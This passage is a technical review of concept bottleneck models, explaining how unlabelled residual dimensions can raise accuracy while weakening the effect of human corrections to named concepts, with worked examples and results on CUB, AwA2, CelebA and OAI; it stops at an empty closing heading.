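# Residual dimensions in concept bottleneck models: accuracy gained and control over decisions lost

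## Concept bottlenecks, corrections and residual dimensions

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that decides in two steps. It first predicts a set of properties that people have named beforehand, then computes its decision from those predictions alone. To identify a bird in a photograph, an ordinary classifier maps the pixels directly to a species, whereas a concept bottleneck model first predicts wing colour, bill shape and a hundred or so other attributes, and then uses them to predict the species. A birdwatcher who doubts the answer can look through the attributes, find that the model has mistaken a brown wing for a black one, correct the value and have the model recompute the species.

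Some face- and animal-recognition systems already worked through human-named attributes in 2009, before the design was called a concept bottleneck, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of a network to have one unit per concept and added a training loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. The listed attributes may not suffice for the task, so many designers have added some unlabelled dimensions, called a residual, alongside the named concepts. This often restores accuracy, but the birdwatcher's correction may then change the decision less than it would without the residual.

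### Training the two parts

Let x denote the photograph, c the list of true concept values (1 if the bird has the attribute, 0 if not) and y the species. The concept predictor g predicts the concepts from the photograph, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f predicts the species from those predicted concepts, ŷ = f(ĉ). The concept loss L_C measures how far each predicted concept is from its label, and the task loss L_Y does the same for the species. The model needs concept labels only during training.

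Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts while g separately learns to predict them, so that f first meets g's imperfect guesses at test time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs, which lets f adapt to the mistakes that g tends to make. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

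where λ sets the weight of the concepts. As λ shrinks to zero the model turns into an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model. Only in joint training does the task loss reach g, and so only there can it bend the meaning of a concept unit to suit the species prediction.

The tests used two datasets that later work has often reused. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes after cleaning. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) data contain 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The OAI task is to predict arthritis severity on a four-level scale, and the concepts are ten graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

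| Training | Species error, CUB | Severity error (root mean square), OAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two regimes. Both tasks had rich concept lists (radiologists use the same knee findings to assign the severity grade), so these results don't show that the loss would be as small with a sparse list.

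### Hard and soft concept values

A predicted concept can reach f as a hard value, 0 or 1, or as a soft value. A soft value is either a probability p or its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. Soft values preserve the concept predictor's uncertainty, but unfortunately they also preserve much other information.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data, then trained a concept predictor on only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer was no for every image, so the labels held no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A concept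 probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Images of different digits lie at different distances, so the probability partly reveals where an image lies relative to the others. Joint training did not cause this, since the researchers trained the concept predictor before introducing the parity task. Hard values do not fully solve the problem either. On the same kind of data, a modest number of meaningless random hard concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

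### What happens when a person corrects a concept

A correction, which most papers call an intervention, replaces a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies and runs f again. It changes only the model's estimate of the wing, so it implies nothing about causes in nature.

If f takes hard values or probabilities, the person's yes or no goes in directly as 1 or 0. If f takes logits, the answer has to be converted. Suppose that the unit for "black wing" gives a logit of 2.0, a probability of about 0.88, and the birdwatcher answers that the wing is not black. A logit of 0 would be the wrong value for this no, because it means an even chance, and a certain no corresponds to minus infinity. Koh and colleagues instead collect the unit's logits over the training set and use the 5th percentile for a no and the 95th for a yes. If the 5th percentile is −4.1, the unit's logit changes by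 −6.1. Their label predictor for birds is a single linear layer, so the score of each species changes by −6.1 times its weight on "black wing". A species with a weight of 0.5 loses about three points and one with a weight of −0.5 gains about three, so a different species may end up with the highest score.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes the percentiles over the predicted probabilities and then converts the result to a logit. That should give nearly the same number as converting first, because the conversion preserves order.

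On CUB, a single answer usually sets several units, because the 112 attributes form 28 groups. "Black wing" and "brown wing", for example, belong to one group, so someone who reports the wing colour sets every unit in it. Koh and colleagues corrected the attributes group by group. When the photograph hid a part, they did not fill in the species' usual value for it.

How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. On the knee X-rays, true values for two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best once all ten were correct, as expected when f is trained on true values. A joint model trained with too little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) became slightly worse when given the true values. The percentile rule is something of a workaround, since a joint bird model whose f took probabilities as input responded better to corrections.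 However, that model's error before any correction was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. Researchers usually summarise such results in an intervention curve, which plots task accuracy against the share of concepts corrected.

The simulated expert in these experiments never errs, which favors correction. The bird data favor it even more. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute values, and each species has its own profile, so a person who supplies all 112 values has in effect named the species.

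### Missing concepts and leaked information

A concept set is incomplete when the input holds information about the label that the named concepts lack. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) expresses this as the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), the information that the input X gives about the label Y beyond what the true concepts C already give. This is close to zero for a complete set. He considers incompleteness normal, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

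*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses an example in which I(Y;X|C) can be calculated by hand. CIFAR-100 has 100 image classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five, and the superclasses serve as the concepts. A model given only the superclass must guess among five classes and will be right 20% of the time. Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and the superclass supplies log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 of them. If the image determines the class, I(Y;X|C) is the remaining 2.32 bits.

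The definition refers to true concept values, not predicted ones. The 112 bird attributes are complete by construction, but the independent model above misidentified 24% of the birds because g predicted some attributes incorrectly from the photographs. Low accuracy therefore does not prove that concepts are missing.

Leakage is information that a concept's representation contains beyond the meaning of its label. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. The unit for concept i may contain more information about another concept j than the true label of i does, I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j), or it may contain more information about the task than that label does, I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y). When representations are continuous and high-dimensional, both forms are hard to measure exactly.

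In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that incomplete concept sets encourage leakage. They generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, labelled an example positive when at least two of them held, and supplied concept labels for only two. A network given the true hard values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (AUC measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A jointly trained bottleneck with two soft units reached 0.999. Information about the third concept had passed through the units named after the other two, and each of these units predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

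### Adding a residual

A residual gives the missing information a place of its own. The model becomes

ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)),

where r maps the input to a number of extra dimensions without concept labels. In the plainest version, which *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes as its main object of study, each concept has a single number and all concepts share one block of residual dimensions. A correction in such a model overwrites an entry of g(x) and leaves r(x) as it was.

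Koh and colleagues had already suggested connecting the input directly to the label to compensate for incomplete concept sets. They warned that one could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the direct connection might also carry information about that concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested spare dimensions a year later, and later authors credit them with what is now called the hybrid concept bottleneck model. They were more concerned with purity than accuracy. They tested a hope associated with concept whitening, a 2020 method that aligns some dimensions with concepts and leaves others free. The hope was that the free dimensions would absorb whatever was missing and so keep the named ones clean. In the three-concept experiment, they added one free unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it. Across random trials, the unit predicted the third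 concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and it sometimes held information about the two named concepts instead. This second problem is duplication, the form of leakage in which the residual repeats what the named concepts already carry.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, added unlabelled units to the bottleneck to improve accuracy. They argued that the number of concept labels otherwise fixes the bottleneck's width, so a short list makes a weak model, and they compared the extra units to the know-how that people use without putting it into words. On CUB, adding 144 unlabelled units to the 112 named ones reduced the species error from 19.9% to 17.7%, and 16 units were enough to reduce it to 18.3%. The extra units may not account for all of this gain, because the model also computes new concept weights for every image. The 112 attributes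 are complete, so the gain cannot come from supplying a missing concept, and the extra units more probably compensated for attributes that g had mispredicted.

The residual also complicates the training regimes. Nobody has labels for its dimensions, so it can't be fitted in advance like g, and Mahinpei and colleagues trained everything jointly. Zabounidis and colleagues use a compromise they call semi-independent training. During training, f receives the true concepts, and the task loss adjusts the residual but not the concept predictor.

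The extra channel in these models has no settled name. Zabounidis and colleagues call it a residual, Sawada and Nakamura call it unsupervised or implicit concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga also writes of bypasses and side channels. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, prefer "sidechannel" and note "sidepath" as another variant. They fit the existing models into one scheme with a concept predictor, a sidechannel predictor and a task predictor. The scheme covers models whose extra channel is a long vector, and also one whose channel only selects which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts.

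### The datasets

CUB exists in several versions, and results on one do not carry over to another. The original has 312 attributes per photograph, each marked by a single crowdworker without expert knowledge, so one worker may call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes found in at least ten species. CUB without majority voting keeps the individual answers, including errors, so two birds of the same species can have different concept values. The incomplete version that Marcou and colleagues use keeps 22 of the 112 attributes, in seven groups that include bill shape, breast colour and tail pattern, but models must still distinguish all 200 species.

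Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, labeled with 85 attributes. The labels are again the same for every image of a kind. The incomplete version of the dataset keeps nine attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

The OAI labels describe individual knees, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different findings. For most findings, the label is one radiologist's reading, and patients who were not assessed for a finding are labeled as not having it.

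CelebA consists of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Researchers treat some of these attributes as concepts and others as the task. In MNIST-Addition, the input is a set of handwritten digits, usually two. The concepts are the digits' values, and the label is their sum. These concepts are complete, but f has to learn to add.

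## Deciding whether a concept set needs a residual

A strict bottleneck, one without a residual, is often less accurate than an ordinary classifier. The concept list may lack something the task needs, the model may predict the listed concepts badly, or its label predictor may be too simple to combine them. A residual can raise accuracy in each case, so a gain after adding one does not show that a concept was missing. It is better to look for the cause with three measurements before adding a residual.

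### Three reference scores

Let B be the accuracy of a black-box network that learns the task without concepts, S the accuracy of a strict bottleneck with hard concept values, and T the accuracy of a label predictor that receives the true concept values instead of predicted ones. The bottleneck's shortfall then splits into two parts:

B − S = (B − T) + (T − S).

T − S is the accuracy the model loses by predicting concepts wrongly. B − T is the part of the shortfall that would remain if every concept value were right. If B − T is negative, decisions based on the true concepts are more accurate than those the black box makes from the image.

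Marcou and colleagues report all three scores for the full and incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, using a linear layer as the label predictor.

| Dataset | Black box (B) | Strict bottleneck (S) | True concepts (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 68.60% | 69.63% | 100.00% |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 64.77% | 47.87% | 84.91% |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 92.93% | 92.30% | 100.00% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 92.50% | 68.20% | 76.20% |

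With the full concept lists, the strict bottleneck's accuracy is within about a point of the black box's or slightly above it, so a residual has almost no accuracy gap to close.

On the 22-concept birds the shortfall is 16.9 points, the sum of −20.1 and 37.0. Given the true values of all 22 concepts, the model would identify the species correctly 84.91% of the time, twenty points more than the black box, so the shortfall comes mainly from errors in the concept predictions. On the nine-concept animals the shortfall is 24.3 points, the sum of 16.3 and 8.0. Even perfect values for stripes, flippers, paws and the other six concepts would leave the model 16.3 points below the black box. The set is therefore missing concepts, and improving the concept predictor could remove at most a third of the shortfall.

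The bird result is possible even with a concept predictor that is fairly good by the usual measure, because a species depends on the whole profile of attributes. The predictor's mean AUC is 0.970 on the 22 concepts, against 0.978 on all 112. But if each of 22 predictions were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 22 would be right for only 32% of the photographs.

A long list tolerates such errors because the profiles of two species usually differ in many places. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, on all 112 attributes. They then rounded its concept predictions to 0 or 1 and assigned each photograph to the species with the nearest profile. The predictions differed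 from that profile in about four attributes on average, yet the assigned species was correct 70.5% of the time. Cutting the list to 22 attributes removes much of this redundancy, so errors that were harmless before can change the assigned species.

The bird list also lacks some information, since T is only 85%. Marcou and colleagues propose a residual model that exceeds 90% after someone corrects all 22 concepts, so its residual seems to supply part of the missing information.

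### How the reference scores can mislead

A weak black box makes it harder to tell that a concept set is missing information. Marcou and colleagues gave their black box a hidden layer with only 20 more units than there are concepts, to match the width of their residual models. The layer has 132 units for the full bird list and 42 for the short one. The black box's accuracy falls from 68.60% with the full list to 64.77% with the short one, probably because the layer is narrower, since the photographs and species are the same. On 22-concept CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga reached 73.31% with a model that had 500 residual dimensions, while his strict bottleneck scored 47.61%, almost the same as Marcou and colleagues' strict bottleneck. Predicting species from the true bird concepts is still more accurate than 73.31%, so the diagnosis holds, but it might not have if the margin had been smaller.

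S can be too high because a leaky bottleneck can make a poor concept list look adequate. When Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the concept list on CUB step by step, performance fell more in bottlenecks that limit leakage than in the others. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the concept predictor and the label predictor are both linear. Their composition is then linear too, so the model can degenerate into an ordinary linear classifier whose accuracy hardly depends on the chosen concepts. The paper proposes adding a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor. For the diagnosis, it is safer to use hard concept values and a concept predictor trained without the task loss.

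T depends on what counts as a true value. With the class-level labels used here, the label predictor only has to look up which class a profile belongs to. Saralajew and colleagues repeated the measurement on CUB with the original per-image answers for the same 112 attributes, and their best label predictor identified 37.5% of the birds instead of all of them. Because those answers contain errors, the researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference and not as a ceiling.

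But errors are only part of the explanation. The class labels and the per-image answers disagree on about 18% of image–attribute pairs, and on about 16% even among answers the crowdworker was certain about. Sometimes the relevant part of the bird isn't visible in the photograph, and sometimes the bird's sex or plumage differs from that of most photographed birds of its species.

Class-level labels inflate T, which weakens the bird diagnosis more than the animal one. With nine concepts on the animals, T is below the black box even with that advantage. On the birds, some of the information that raises T to 84.91% is not available to a person looking at the photographs. A concept predictor can't detect an attribute that isn't visible in the photograph either, and can only predict the species from other cues and fill in the usual value.

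A strict bottleneck that beats its own T is also a warning sign. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck on the per-image labels, and it reached 58.2%, about twenty points above the 37.5% that the labels themselves supported. Rounding the concept predictions did not remove the excess, since a linear classifier fitted to the rounded values still reached 52.1%. The concept values evidently carried information about the species beyond what the annotations record. In such a case, S no longer measures the accuracy that the concept list itself can support.

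### Missing information or too simple a label predictor

A low T can also have two causes. The concept set may be incomplete, in which case I(Y;X|C) is above zero and no label predictor can recover the missing information. Or the concepts may determine the label, but the label predictor's limited expressivity prevents it from computing the label from them. Debot and Marra illustrate the second cause with exclusive or (XOR), where the label y is 1 when exactly one of two concepts c₁ and c₂ is 1.

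The two concepts determine y completely, so I(Y;X|C) is zero. A linear label predictor answers 1 when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b > 0. To get all four combinations right, it would need

- b ≤ 0 for (0, 0),
- w₁ + b > 0 for (1, 0),
- w₂ + b > 0 for (0, 1),
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for (1, 1).

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, which contradicts the last condition. A linear layer can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they are equally common.

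Adding a residual with two dimensions to this model raises its accuracy from 75% to 100%. The residual network receives the input, so it can compute both concepts and learn z₁, "c₁ but not c₂", and z₂, "c₂ but not c₁". The label predictor outputs 1 when z₁ + z₂ > 0.5, which is always correct. Accuracy rises even though the concepts already determine everything in the residual. The decision now depends only on z₁ and z₂, so correcting c₁ does not change it.

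A label predictor with a hidden layer could compute the same two combinations from the concepts, and correcting a concept would then affect the label through them. For XOR, adding the product c₁c₂ as an input is enough, because y = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂.

A linear layer fails on XOR because the label 1 covers two opposite profiles, (1, 0) and (0, 1). CUB and AwA2 don't cause this problem because each class has a single profile. For a class with profile p, the score Σ(2pᵢ − 1)cᵢ − Σpᵢ is linear in the concepts and equals minus the number of places where c and p differ. Picking the class with the highest score therefore means picking the nearest profile, which identifies every class whose profile is unique. The scores of 84.91% and 76.20% should then be below 100% mainly because some classes share a profile, so the concepts lack the information to tell them apart. This can be checked without training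 by counting profiles, because if all classes are equally common, the highest possible T is the number of distinct profiles divided by the number of classes.

MNIST-Addition has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since ten pairs of digits add up to nine. Although the digits determine the sum, Debot and Marra found that models with linear label predictors were accurate only when they relied on the residual. Their models decide separately whether each possible sum is correct, and when both digits are 0 or 1, deciding whether the sum is 1 is the XOR problem.

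However, the output format is part of the problem. A linear layer that picks the highest-scoring sum could add digits d₁ and d₂ perfectly by giving each candidate sum s the score 2s(d₁ + d₂) − s², which is largest at s = d₁ + d₂.

Debot and Marra also tried a richer label predictor. They took the model whose extra channel selects among logic rules and gave it rules from a decision tree fitted to true concepts and labels. The model could then reach almost perfect accuracy on MNIST-Addition from the concepts alone, so the residual had been compensating for the label predictor rather than for missing concepts.

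Measuring T with several label predictors is therefore worthwhile. If a small neural network or a set of decision trees does much better than a linear layer, the concepts hold information that the linear layer cannot use. When Saralajew and colleagues compared predictors on the per-image bird labels, a two-layer network and boosted decision trees did only slightly better than a linear model, which suggests that the annotations limited performance. The test is less conclusive with few training examples, because a flexible predictor may overfit and score low.

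### What each remedy costs

If T is below B for every label predictor, the most direct remedy is to add the missing concepts. On AwA2, going from nine concepts to 85 raises the strict bottleneck's accuracy from 68.20% to 92.30%, almost the same as the black box's, and every decision still goes through named attributes. The drawback is that someone has to label each new concept for every training example.

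Automatic concept discovery reduces the labelling work, but Espinosa Zarlenga reads the published results as showing that such models still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. The methods also need concepts that people can put into words and a foundation model that understands the domain, which may not be available for a specialised medical task.

*AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small concept set without manual annotations. It matches its black-box teacher on most of six image datasets and comes within two points on two others, Dogs-10 and ISIC-7. Choosing concepts well may therefore matter more than having many of them, at least for tasks like these. Automatic concept sets also need to be tested under correction, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) finds, on an artificial robot task where the missing concept is known, that correcting concepts from automated sets can make models less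 accurate.

A richer label predictor takes little compute to train and requires no new labels. It is the right remedy when T rises with a more flexible predictor, but it doesn't help when information is missing. It also makes the decision rule harder for a person to read. With a linear layer, the birdwatcher can see how much "black wing" counts towards each species, which is much harder with a neural network. Rules, shallow trees or a few products of concepts fall between the two in readability. Debot and Marra note that a readable but weak label predictor has to rely more on its residual, so its weights are easy to read but many of them belong to unnamed dimensions.

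When T is well above S, one should first try to improve the concept predictor. More or cleaner concept labels, a better image encoder or sharper photographs may help. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a training loss that transfers knowledge from a linear classifier on the same image features into the bottleneck, and reports a smaller accuracy gap without a residual. One should check such a gain for leakage, since training the bottleneck to imitate a classifier can encourage the concept values to carry class information.

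Another option is to accept the lower accuracy. On the nine-concept animals the loss is 24 points, and Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good argument for accepting a loss that large, citing user studies in which people put accuracy before interpretability. That seems right for a model that works unattended, but less clearly so where an expert reviews each case. If the expert can supply the correct values for all the concepts, the accuracy of an independently trained bottleneck is T by construction. On the 22-concept birds, that would raise accuracy from about 48% to about 85%.

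A small residual makes most sense when T stays below B for every label predictor and nobody can name or afford to label what is missing. CelebA is close to this case. Debot and Marra predict whether a face looks young or attractive from the remaining attributes, which do not determine the answer. With a residual, part of each decision rests on dimensions no one can inspect, and the extra capacity may not help. In the robot benchmark, the missing concept is foot shape. A classifier trained on a concept embedding model's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the model itself made little use of the information.

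A residual is the wrong first remedy when the label predictor is too simple or the concepts are merely hard to predict, though it may still improve accuracy. On the 22-concept bird data, Marcou and colleagues' concept embedding model, which has extra capacity of this sort, reached 64.77%, the same as the black box. But some of that gain probably comes from encoding information about the bill or breast a second time, outside the named concept values. The model then has two estimates of the same attribute, and a birdwatcher can correct only one.

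## Why correcting a concept changes less once a residual is added

A correction usually leaves the residual unchanged, which Marcou and colleagues give as a reason why a residual may weaken corrections. If the residual contains its own estimate of the corrected attribute, the correction's effect on the decision depends on how much weight training gave that estimate relative to the named concept's value.

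### A concept and its copy

Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a crow from a single hard concept c, "black wing". Its score is 4c − 2, and it answers yes if the score is above zero. In one photograph of a crow, glare makes the wing look grey, so the concept predictor outputs c = 0 and the score is −2. When a birdwatcher corrects c to 1, the score rises to +2 and the answer changes to yes.

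Now add one residual dimension r, and suppose it has learned to copy the predicted value of c. The score becomes

a·c + b·r − 2.

If the label predictor trains on predicted concepts, c and r are equal on every training photograph. The score is −2 when both are 0 and a + b − 2 when both are 1. All weights with a + b = 4 therefore give the same scores and loss as the original model, so the training data provide no reason to prefer one split over another.

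The correction sets c to 1 but leaves r at 0, so the new score is a − 2. If a and b are both 2, the score is 0, exactly between yes and no. If the weights are a = 1 on the concept and b = 3 on the copy, the score is −1 and the prediction is still no. Weights of a = −1 and b = 5 would also fit the training data, and then the birdwatcher's correct answer would lower the score to −3.

Test accuracy does not reveal which split a model has, because c and r also agree on new photographs until someone makes a correction.

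### Why the size of the residual matters

A larger residual can hold more copies of the concept. With m copies, the training data fix only the sum of the m + 1 weights, which is 4 here. Many training procedures include weight decay, a small penalty on squared weights. For a fixed sum, this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal (3² + 1² = 10, but 2² + 2² = 8), so the concept's weight falls to 4/(m + 1).

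| Copies in the residual | Weight left on the concept | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −1.75 |

Gradient descent produces the same split without the penalty if all the weights start at zero. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on these identical inputs stay equal.

Copies on a larger scale take even more of the weight. If a single copy has the values 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the weights must satisfy a + 2b = 4, and the sum of their squares is smallest at a = 0.8 and b = 1.6. Correcting the concept then moves the score only to −1.2. This can easily happen because a concept probability cannot exceed 1, while residual dimensions often have no upper limit.

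Correcting more concepts doesn't make up for the lost weight. If the residual contains three copies of every concept, correcting any number of concepts shifts the score only a quarter as much as it would without the copies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a wider residual may improve performance but makes the concepts less important.

### What the example assumes

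The example assumes that the residual copies the predicted concept exactly, including its mistakes. A residual that held only information missing from the concepts would take no weight from c, and a correction would keep its full effect of four points. Real residuals probably fall between these two cases. One dimension might estimate wing colour from a different part of the photograph and be right in some cases where the concept predictor is wrong. The label predictor then becomes more accurate by combining the two estimates, but correcting the remaining mistakes has less effect.

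The example also assumes that the label predictor trains on predicted concepts. If it trains on true ones, c and r differ whenever the concept predictor makes a mistake. Suppose training fits the score to a target of +2 for crows and −2 for other birds, and only crows have black wings. A crow whose black wing the predictor missed has c = 1 and r = 0, so a − 2 = 2 and a = 4. Correctly predicted crows still require a + b = 4, so b = 0. Training on true concepts therefore restores the full effect of a correction, provided the concept predictor makes some mistakes on the training photographs. A large network may memorise those photographs and make almost no mistakes, and then the original ambiguity about how to split the weight between a and b nearly returns.

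The label predictor in the example is linear. A nonlinear one trained on predicted concepts has no training examples with c = 1 and r = 0, so its response to a correction could be almost anything.

A residual can learn a copy of a named concept because, in joint training, the task loss favours any residual feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not a concept already provides it. For example, wing colour helps to identify a crow, but early in training the concept unit does not yet predict wing colour well, so the residual may learn it too.

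### Early evidence of copying

In the three-concept experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, the free unit sometimes duplicated named concepts even though all three concepts were statistically independent. It predicted the two named concepts with average AUCs of 0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 0.3. These averages are at chance level, but the spreads are much wider than chance would produce. With 1,000 test examples, the AUC of an unrelated unit would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.02. In some runs the unit must therefore have carried information about a named concept, sometimes with the sign reversed, since an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1.

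The same reasoning casts some doubt on their conclusion, based on an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, that the free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept. Training does not determine the sign of an unlabelled unit, so the unit may have learned the concept in many runs but with the sign reversed in some of them.

The free unit made the named units somewhat purer. Their AUCs for the missing concept fell from about 0.75 to 0.68 and 0.69, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 in a model with labels for all three concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues did not correct any concepts, so their experiment shows that duplication occurs but not how it affects decisions.

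### Large residuals that made corrections ineffective

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested corrections in *Concept Embedding Models*. They trained hybrid bottlenecks jointly, with a linear label predictor and 15 unlabelled dimensions for each named concept, or 1,680 for the 112 concepts used for CUB.

In their CelebA task, each class was one of the 256 possible combinations of the eight most balanced face attributes, but they deliberately provided only six of those attributes as concepts. The hybrid for this task had 90 unlabelled dimensions.

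| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CelebA, 6 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck, hard values | 67.11% | 24.23% |
| Strict bottleneck, soft values | 72.98% | 25.07% |
| Hybrid with a residual | 70.70% | 30.24% |
| Same network without concept labels | 73.41% | 26.80% |

On CelebA, the residual raised the soft bottleneck's accuracy by about five points. On CUB, where the concept list is complete, it brought no clear gain, and the 95% interval for the hybrid's accuracy is 64.3% to 77.7%.

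The hybrid still reached 77.15% accuracy when the researchers kept only a random quarter of the CUB concepts. The strict bottlenecks lost much more accuracy with fewer concepts. This difference suggests that the hybrid's decisions didn't depend much on the values of the named concepts.

The researchers then corrected randomly chosen concepts and averaged the results over five trained models. On CUB, they corrected one group of related attributes at a time. Corrections had little effect on the hybrid's accuracy, and after several of them even the strict bottlenecks were more accurate. Passing logits instead of probabilities to the label predictor made no difference. The CUB result is especially striking because the full set of 112 attributes identifies the species.

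Deliberately setting concepts to wrong values did not make the hybrid much worse either. This helps separate two explanations for why corrections have little effect. Corrections can fail because they erase useful information that had leaked into a soft concept value, but then wrong values should do at least as much damage as right ones. If neither makes much difference, the label predictor probably gives the named values little weight, as in the crow example. With 15 exact copies of a concept, a correction would have a sixteenth of its original effect.

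A model can evidently represent its concepts well and still make little use of them. All the models predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy did not reveal the hybrid's weaker response to corrections. Neither did the concept alignment score introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which groups examples by their internal representation and checks whether members of a group share the same concept label. On both image datasets the hybrid scored slightly higher than the soft strict bottleneck (83.2 against 80.8 on CUB, 77.5 against 75.6 on CelebA).

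The researchers compared these hybrids with their own design, the concept embedding model, and made both equally wide. The new design represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction switches the whole vector to the right one, so any copies of the concept inside it can change too. The researchers varied the width of both designs but measured the effect of corrections at different widths only for the new one. The experiment therefore shows that a large, jointly trained residual can make corrections nearly useless, but not whether a small one would.

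### A residual that left corrections effective

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez reported the opposite result. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the label and make corrections ineffective, but Havasi and colleagues concluded that this did not happen in their models.

Their label predictor receives hard concept values and a residual of yes-or-no units, which they call latent concepts. Training maximises

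log p(c|x) + log E_z[p(y|c, z)],

where x is the input, c the true concept values, y the label and z the residual, which the model samples from its prediction for x. The label predictor thus learns from true concepts, and the residual improves the objective only by adding something to them.

The concept predictor is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the concepts one at a time and takes the earlier ones into account. On CUB with all concepts and no residual, this raised the share of photographs with every concept predicted correctly from 68.0% to 81.4%. Species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, close to the best soft bottleneck's 82.7%.

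It also lets one correction change other concepts. Suppose the model first gives "black back" a probability of 0.5, then gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9 if the back is black and 0.1 if it is not. When a birdwatcher confirms a black wing, the method weights each sampled set of concepts by the probability the model gave to a black wing in that sample. Samples with a black back get nine times the weight of the others, so the probability of a black back rises to 0.9.

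The researchers tested a 100-unit residual on CUB and a 20-unit residual on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", derived from patients' vital signs. To make the concept sets incomplete, they trained models on only some of the concept groups.

With the residual, the models matched the accuracy of leaky soft bottlenecks. On the hospital data, corrections worked just as well as in a model trained on all the concepts without a residual. On CUB, corrections were less effective in models trained with only one or two concept groups, but this gap closed quickly as the number of groups increased.

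However, the method takes longer to train than an ordinary hard bottleneck. On the hospital data, an epoch took 309 seconds instead of 27, and training needed 30 epochs instead of 20.

Havasi and colleagues also proposed a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), the share of the available information about the label that the concepts supply. The score is 1 when the concepts supply all of it, and would be 0.65 in the CIFAR-100 example, where the superclass supplies 4.32 of 6.64 bits. To estimate the score, they train a small network to predict the residual from the concepts, then compare the label predictions made with the predicted residual to those made with the actual one.

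This estimate cannot detect a residual that merely copies the concepts. The small network can predict such a residual perfectly from the concepts, so both sets of predictions agree and the score is 1, even if the label predictor puts nearly all its weight on the copies. A high score therefore means that the concepts contain the necessary information, but it takes a separate test to show whether correcting them changes the decision.

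But the small network also lets the model run without the actual residual, by predicting it from the concepts. If someone corrects a concept and the model then predicts the residual again, any copy of that concept in the residual changes too. In the crow example, r would become 1 and the score would reach +2 however the weights are split.

### Why the two results differ

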